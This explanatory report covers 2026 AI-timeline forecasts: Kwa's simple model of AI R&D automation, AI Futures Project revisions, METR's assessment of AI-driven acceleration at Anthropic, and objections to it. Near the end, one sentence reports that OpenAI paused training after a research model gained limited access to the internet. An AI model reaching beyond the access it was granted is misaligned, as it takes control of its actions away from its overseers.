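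He called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence available, but it made him nervous. The people who timed the longer tasks seemed to be more skilled than those who timed the short ones. A model that gets better at some tasks can also end up with a shorter measured horizon, because the improvement changes the slope of the whole fitted curve.

Kokotajlo also worried that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027, since longer tasks cost much more to build and to test on people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a 16-hour horizon needs only 3.4 more doublings to reach a month of work, which would take about 15 months at the rate measured since 2023. But METR can't use its current tasks to confirm those doublings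 or to tell whether each one is taking less time than the last.

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. With a good study every six months, one could estimate when AI was likely to make every engineer ten times as productive, but no such series of studies existed in December 2025. He guessed that when AI reached that point, it would also be getting good at choosing experiments, and he trusted that guess more than any particular threshold on METR's scale.

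## Eight parameters instead of thirty-three: Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was very complex. Kwa also objected to its reliance on time horizons, which seemed too poorly defined to determine the one parameter that could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do, with a median date of 2032 for passing 99%.

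### The two equations

The first equation describes software progress:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

- *S* is software efficiency, as in Davidson's model, and d*S*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises.
- *L* is human labour.
- *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- *C* is physical compute.
- α and ζ (zeta) determine how much research increases with more labour and more compute.
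- β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant research effort multiplies efficiency by the same factor every year. If β is 1, it only adds the same amount every year.

The second equation gives the automated share:

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*E*₅₀ ÷ (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

*C* × *S* is effective compute, and *E*₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter *v* is the speed of automation. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated takes e^(1/*v*) times as much effective compute, or about 20 times as much if 1/*v* is 3. The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits the intuition that, once AI does most of the work, each further improvement automates a constant fraction of what remains.

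The term *L* ÷ (1 − *f*) comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If a project takes 100 days and AI does half the work almost instantly, people still need 50 days for the rest, so the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 99% of the work, one day remains and the project goes 100 times as fast. Both examples follow the most pessimistic case in Davidson's model.

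In Kwa's model, 99% automation gives a 100-fold gain in labour, as if the company had 100 times as many staff. Research speeds up much less, because those staff would share the same compute and slow each other down. With α at 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, research goes 100^0.21 ≈ 2.6 times as fast.

### Inputs and conservative assumptions

Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", based on other timeline models and on asking around.

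| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5× a year |
| 1/*v*, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| *f*, automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| α ÷ (α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| *L*, human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *C*, compute | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then 2× in 2030, slowing to 1.25× by 2058 |

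Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that push the date later. First, time horizons don't grow superexponentially. Instead, software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year. Second, AI never automates all of the work, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually automates all coding. Third, tasks can't substitute for one another at all, while the AI Futures Model allows a little substitution.

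The fivefold figure is above the usual estimate of threefold for pretraining but below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for all stages of training, so it isn't obviously cautious. Kwa's model combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, which makes the date earlier because enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either one eventually limits progress.

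### Calculating the date by hand

The second equation is easier to use in terms of odds, the automated share divided by the share that people still do:

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = (effective compute ÷ *E*₅₀)^*v*

At 50% automation the odds are 1, and at 99% they are 99. If 1/*v* is 3, getting from one to the other takes 99³ ≈ 970,000 times as much effective compute, or about 6 orders of magnitude. Software growing fivefold and compute growing 2.6-fold make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, or 1.11 orders of magnitude:

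6 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 5.4 years

Going from 25% to 99% automation means raising the odds from 1/3 to 99, a factor of 297. That requires growth by a factor of 297³, or 7.4 orders of magnitude, which takes about 6.7 years. The table lists the wait from January 2026 for these and two other thresholds.

| Automated in January 2026 | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Years to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
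| 25% | 3.9 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

The estimated date therefore depends heavily on the choice of 99%. With the same inputs, a threshold of 90% for the share of AI research that AI must do before the field is transformed makes the date nearly three years earlier, and a threshold of 99.9% makes it nearly three years later.

The hand calculation gives mid-2031 if half the work was automated at the start and about September 2032 if a quarter was. Kwa gives the model's median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The hand calculation leaves out the slower growth of compute and labour after 2029 and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, both of which make the date later. It also leaves out the help that researchers get from automation, which makes the date earlier.

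With half the work automated at the start, 1/*v* at 3, and α, ζ and β near the middle of their ranges (0.21, 0.69 and 0.65), solving both equations in small steps gives 99% automation after about six and a half years, in mid-2032. Software growth falls from fivefold a year to a little under threefold by 2031. Without any help from automation, reaching 99% would take only about eight months longer. Most of the progress towards 99% in Kwa's model therefore comes from human research and growing compute, with a smaller part from AI speeding up its own development.

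### Which inputs move the date

Kwa varied each parameter in turn while sampling the others from their ranges. Slower automation and a higher β delay the date most. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/*v* is above about 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. With β at 0.9, close to the top of its range, the median is still 2034. Kwa concludes that both 1/*v* and β would have to be high to push the date beyond 2036.

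The hand calculation shows why 1/*v* matters so much. Going from 50% to 99% takes 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute if 1/*v* is 1.5, and 8.4 if it is 4.2. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that takes 2.7 years in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

Labour's share of research has little effect on the result. Kwa explains that automation multiplies labour quickly and investment multiplies compute quickly, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. One reader changed the first equation so that a shortage of labour or compute could hold up research, which delayed the date by perhaps two years. The reader then removed software progress entirely and still got 99% automation by 2045, from growth in compute alone. The automation curve and the compute forecast therefore account for much of the result. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked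 for ideas on how to measure it.

### What a simpler model gains and loses

A reader can check the main result with a calculator and see which assumptions to dispute. The two large uncertainties Kwa names are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automating real work. With 33 parameters, readers would find it much harder to tell whether two forecasters disagree about the world or about a setting neither has thought about. Kwa accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit.

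A less detailed model may miss important effects. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved later by several years, mainly because its members modelled AI's contribution to research more carefully. Kwa reduces that contribution to a single term and treats coding and research taste as one skill. The model therefore can't show what happens if AI becomes much better than people at choosing experiments, and Kwa uses it only to estimate when AI can do the research, not how fast progress goes afterwards. Like the AI Futures Model, Kwa's model leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy.

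Leaving out an uncertain parameter also doesn't make the future less uncertain. A developer of the AI Futures Model thought Kwa's version gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that an overall view should be more uncertain than the model, but that artificially widening the model's ranges to match would be a mistake, because the extra doubt usually comes from things the model doesn't cover. That is reasonable as long as people don't quote the model's range as a complete forecast. Kwa comes close to doing so in the note by predicting that "any reasonable timelines model" will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down.

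The similar dates from the two models are weak evidence that either is right. Kwa based the new model on the old one and took many of the inputs from existing forecasts, so a mistake that forecasters share would affect both.

Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little before 2025. That fact still rules out some combinations of inputs. Suppose AI could do half the work in January 2026 and effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year. Then AI could already do 23% of the work in January 2024 if 1/*v* is 4.2, but only 3% if 1/*v* is 1.5. The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with so little automation before 2025. A high automated share in 2026 therefore makes fast automation more likely, because the share must have risen from almost nothing.

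Kwa sampled the two inputs independently, so the simulations include many combinations that don't fit this history. Linking the inputs would widen the forecast. The hand calculation gives a wait of 2.7 years with a high starting share and fast automation, and 9.3 years with a low share and slow automation. The other two combinations give 3.3 and 7.5 years, which are closer to the middle.

### Estimating the automated share

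A forecaster can use Amdahl's law to work out *f* from AI's uplift to research. An uplift of 2 means that AI has automated half the work. Estimates from two dates would also give *v*, the input with the largest effect. To estimate the uplift, Kwa suggested running experiments, studying records of how people use coding agents, and asking employees of AI companies.

Experiments have become harder to run. METR's study from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, and METR began a larger study that August (METR, 2026). By the following February, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the people AI helped least, which would make the measured speed-up too low.

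METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of AI use from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. By Amdahl's law, this means AI had automated between 33% and 92% of that work. These figures don't apply to the whole job, because the transcripts cover only tasks on which people had chosen to use AI.

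In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. If those figures are treated as uplift, the automated share rose from 23% to 50%. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, 1/*v* would be about 2.1, towards the fast end of Kwa's range. But the same people expected the multiple to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a 1/*v* of 6.3, well outside the range. METR doubted that the gains were as large as reported, and its own staff gave the lowest figures of any group.

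The AI Futures Project has since made uplift its preferred way to forecast the Automated Coder. In the simplest version, which has three parameters, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. This is almost the same as Kwa's automation curve, because under Amdahl's law uplift minus 1 equals the odds *f* ÷ (1 − *f*). Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a threshold uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Kwa's curve has a doubling time of nearly ten months when 1/*v* is 3. A doubling time of five months corresponds to a 1/*v* of about 1.5, the fastest value Kwa considered. But Kokotajlo's figure is for coding alone, which may be easier to automate than the rest of AI research.

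Kwa's later estimate also suggests faster automation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code, though others at METR disagreed.

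That figure means each researcher works 2.5 times as fast, which helps more than having 2.5 times as many researchers. In the AI Futures Model, multiplying the number of coders by *n* has the same effect as making each one √*n* times as fast. By that rule, a 2.5-fold uplift equals having 6.25 times as many people, and AI would have automated 84% of the work by mid-2026. With 1/*v* at 3 and 13-fold growth, the automated share would reach 99% in late 2029.

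In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence for a still larger uplift. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to produce this effect, because algorithms are only part of AI progress and labour is only part of algorithmic research. She called the figure very uncertain.

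By the square-root rule, a tenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 100 times as many people, which would mean that AI had already automated 99% of the work, about six years ahead of Kwa's median. Yet Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still placed full automation in the future, though sooner than he had expected. Either the speed-up is well below tenfold or the conversion to an automated share fails at high values. The conversion uses Amdahl's law, which divides work into tasks that AI does almost instantly and tasks on which it doesn't help at all, so it could fail if AI also helps people with tasks that it can't do alone.

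The uplift may be lower because automation may not have caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speed-ups, with Anthropic's coming a year later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the cause that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't use it to estimate *f*.

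## How forecasters revised their estimates during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, each time towards earlier dates. In April its members changed two inputs to their existing model. In August they added new ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. In November they responded to METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, by an amount that was very unlikely under their model.

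### April: a faster trend in task length

For the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

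Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

By a rough calculation, the faster trend mattered more than the lower requirement in Kokotajlo's revision. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, so its 80% horizon was probably about an hour. Getting from there to three working years takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. The faster trend accounts for about three-quarters of the 25 months saved. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than that, probably because he gives a lot of weight to superexponential growth, which already made the wait shorter.

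Changing both inputs in response to Opus 4.6 risks counting the same evidence twice. Changing both makes sense if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but not if the only reason to lower the requirement was that horizons had grown quickly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI would automate their work even sooner than the two forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these predictions a little weight, since there would have been good reason to doubt that automation was coming soon if nobody at the companies believed it.

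### Greenblatt's change of direction

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research moved his estimate to a later date, and in 2026 he moved it earlier. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. In August he lowered this to 15%, and lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

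Greenblatt had thought AI might be able to complete eight-hour tasks by the time GPT-5 came out, but GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours. He expected this length, called the time horizon, to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would need four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, to which he gave about a 25% chance. After that milestone, he expected AI to take around two more years to automate research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research.

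By the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) attributes much of the change to AI's performance on software projects whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt had AI agents work on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. Agents can write their own tests for such projects and revise the program until it passes, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected.

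He considered this truly superexponential growth, which he had thought unlikely to matter much so early. In August 2025 he had given a 10% to 15% chance that such growth would double the pace before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, while Kokotajlo had given about 35%. But his new evidence covers only one kind of work. Much AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try, and he thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. On a difficult AI research problem, his agents made only about a week's progress and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

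Greenblatt's March 2026 probability was close to his first, but it covered a shorter period. Assuming the same chance every year, his three estimates correspond to about 7% a year at the start of 2025, 5% that August and 12% in March 2026. A forecaster who gives the same probability for the same deadline a year later in effect expects faster progress than before.

### August: coding uplift and revenue

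By August, time horizons had become hard to measure and still lacked an agreed threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters therefore added coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, two measures that they could extrapolate to a threshold. They call these measures anchors.

If uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

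Kokotajlo's inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20, which give the 21 months calculated earlier. In the table, one input changes at a time, and the count starts in August 2026.

| Input changed | New value | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift | 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift | 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
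| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 months | early 2030 |
| Threshold | 10 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Threshold | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The choice of threshold affects the date less here than it did for time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic had once chosen horizons that differed by a factor of 80, but few people would put the uplift from an Automated Coder far outside the range from 10 to 32. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the date by only nine months. The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32. The forecasters lowered this figure because companies can also use AI labour less efficiently than the model assumes.

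Current uplift is harder to settle. METR's experiment with open-source developers found an uplift factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and the figure for coding alone should be higher. Kwa estimated in July that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive overall. The figure for coding alone should again be higher, so Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 looks low.

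The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed the release of Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

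People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that doesn't necessarily make the estimated doubling time wrong. If Anthropic's staff always report three times the real gain, only the starting point is wrong. A reported uplift of 4 (a gain of 3) would really be 2 (a gain of 1), which adds about eight months to the wait if the doubling time is five months. If staff exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic, the doubling time is wrong too. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

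For the revenue anchor, the forecasters assume that a leading company's revenue grows exponentially with the ability of its models, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. If an Automated Coder would bring in ten times today's revenue, the wait is 12 months at tenfold annual growth and 14 to 17 months at the slower rates. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows how much revenue an Automated Coder would produce.

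Each forecaster ran the model with each of the three anchors and combined the results in a mixture, giving uplift the most weight. They then adjusted the combined forecast using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
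|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both about half a year earlier than in April. Their 10% dates are five months apart, while their 90% dates are forty years apart. Most of their disagreement is about what happens if AI doesn't automate coding soon.

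### Whether the anchors are independent

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and it made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement among the three anchors is good evidence that none of them contains a large error of its own, such as an unlucky choice of tasks in METR's set, but it doesn't rule out errors they share. Each anchor sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same simulation then estimates when that much will be available, using the same forecasts of compute and staff. If compute grows more slowly than expected, all three dates move later.

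The anchors also rely on the same few years of progress. Better coding models have longer horizons, help programmers more and earn more money, so a temporary burst of progress would raise all three measures. Anthropic supplies much of the evidence for both uplift and revenue. The same people chose every threshold, already knowing roughly when they expected an Automated Coder. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have biased them. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before he set his inputs for that anchor.

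Kokotajlo also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario as a check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and in July they revised this to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't depend on the model, but it assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even though the scenario's later events happen much faster than its early ones. The estimated pace also depends on the averaging method. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

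### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November, outside forecasters had to infer the effect of AI on AI research from surveys, public models and code counts. METR then published what its staff had found inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

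The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, a wider range than the confidence interval. Including models from all developers reduces it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only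 at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's staff also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

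Outsiders can check the arithmetic on the benchmark scores but not the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected. Even the full evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

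The assessment also showed how much a forecaster could miss by relying on public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

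### Keeping the simulated futures that fit

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings imply AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. This roughly matches a simple calculation: progress was running at 1.9 times the normal rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large in November 2026 at under 4%.

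The forecasters filtered their simulations instead of choosing new inputs by hand. Each simulated future includes the dates of the milestones and the speed-up from AI in every month. The forecasters kept only the futures in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate, and took the new dates from those.

In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 simulated futures have slow automation and 1,000 have fast automation. The speed-up matches in 1% of the slow futures and 25% of the fast ones, which leaves 90 slow futures and 250 fast ones. The share with fast automation therefore rises from 10% to 74%. Every other input that tends to go with a large speed-up shifts in the same way, which keeps the inputs consistent with one another.

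The filtered model gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The forecasters also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the dates later because many futures that reach 1.7 by November do so after growing faster than that.

Filtering treats METR's estimate as a fact, though METR considered a total acceleration of 1.3 possible. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24. A forecaster who starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7 would need evidence 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one to reach 50%. METR's public evidence may not be that strong, given how much the estimate changes with the method of analysis.

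However, the 4% figure came from a model, and by November there were already reasons to doubt it. About six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of that AI, had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had also underestimated the effect, expecting AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

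When a model assigns such a low probability to what then seems to happen, its structure may be wrong as well as its inputs. Filtering can't fix the structure, because every remaining future comes from the same equations. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also compared the filtered model with several simpler methods, most of which assume no further acceleration.

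| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising at its recent rate | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing at its recent rate | late 2027 |
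| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | sometime in 2027 |

Where the table gives two dates, they rest on different assumptions. The two dates for research taste differ in whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the later date comes from accepting the staff's reports of past uplift, and the earlier one comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips.

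These methods use much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement means even less than the August anchors' did. But they show that the forecast doesn't depend only on the filtered model. Several would still put SAR in 2027 or 2028 even if AI stopped speeding up research any further.

The forecasters settled on later dates than the filtered model's. All of them expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Lifland's change was more striking, because when *AI 2027* came out he expected a superhuman coder around 2030, and he now expected AI to take over the whole research process about three years before that.

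### Objections to the November forecast

In late November, Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written a largely supportive explanation of METR's findings, argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were changing their dates too quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with late dates accept that AI may automate its own field but think it will then lack data or practice in other kinds of work. METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds about the step from SAR to TED-AI. This is a good objection to the 35% to 65%, which depends on that step taking only months, but it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR.

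Tadepalli's next objection applies to both milestones. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

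If experiment compute is double the earlier trend, software improves 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast with no extra labour. Tadepalli calculates that this makes overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

That matters for the forecast because chips are harder to multiply than AI labour. A company can move them from other uses to experiments only once, and then has to wait for new ones. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and doesn't measure it. If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also partly responsible for what the compute contributed.

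Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls that AI made their work 12 times as fast in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both cited them as support for a large uplift. Tadepalli later calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would be equivalent to having 49 times the staff under the square-root rule used earlier, so Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best AI. By Greenblatt's formula, it should also be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

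OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the latest AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. However, the question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an already useful model, rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. It also comes from a different company. Tadepalli thought the true uplift was only a little higher than 1.3.

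Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. If better internal models had given Anthropic and OpenAI a growing advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its new models had closed much of the gap in released models. The companies may still have stronger models they haven't released. The recovery is also stronger evidence against a growing lead than against a general acceleration.

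In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with moving the dates earlier but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if development continued at full speed and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that many people should have changed their views months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration. Someone who had already taken those statements into account should revise their estimate less in response to METR's report than someone who had ignored them.

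Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment and hadn't seen the removed evidence, found that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next. The objections about compute and self-reported uplift also apply to this extrapolation. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the feedback that the extrapolation relies on is much weaker than the recent pace suggests.

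### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project attached its no-slowdown condition to the August and November dates because the forecasters considered this more informative than guessing how likely governments and companies are to impose slowdowns of various sizes. The condition also suits the forecast's purpose, because the forecasters want companies to pause or slow development. A company deciding whether to do so needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, so a forecast that already included its decision would be much less useful to it.

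When a forecast is just above 50%, even a small chance of a slowdown can bring it below 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 55% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 25% with one. The overall chance falls below 50% once the chance of a slowdown exceeds one in six. So someone can agree with the project that SAR is likely in 2027 assuming no slowdown, and still bet against SAR arriving by then.

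By late 2026, some AI developers had slowed their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

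So far these pauses hardly change the forecast. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Even a full six-week delay would be short compared with the roughly 16 months between the earliest and latest dates in the table of methods. Longer or repeated pauses would matter more, especially if several companies agreed to them, because a company that pauses alone may only let a competitor reach the milestone first.

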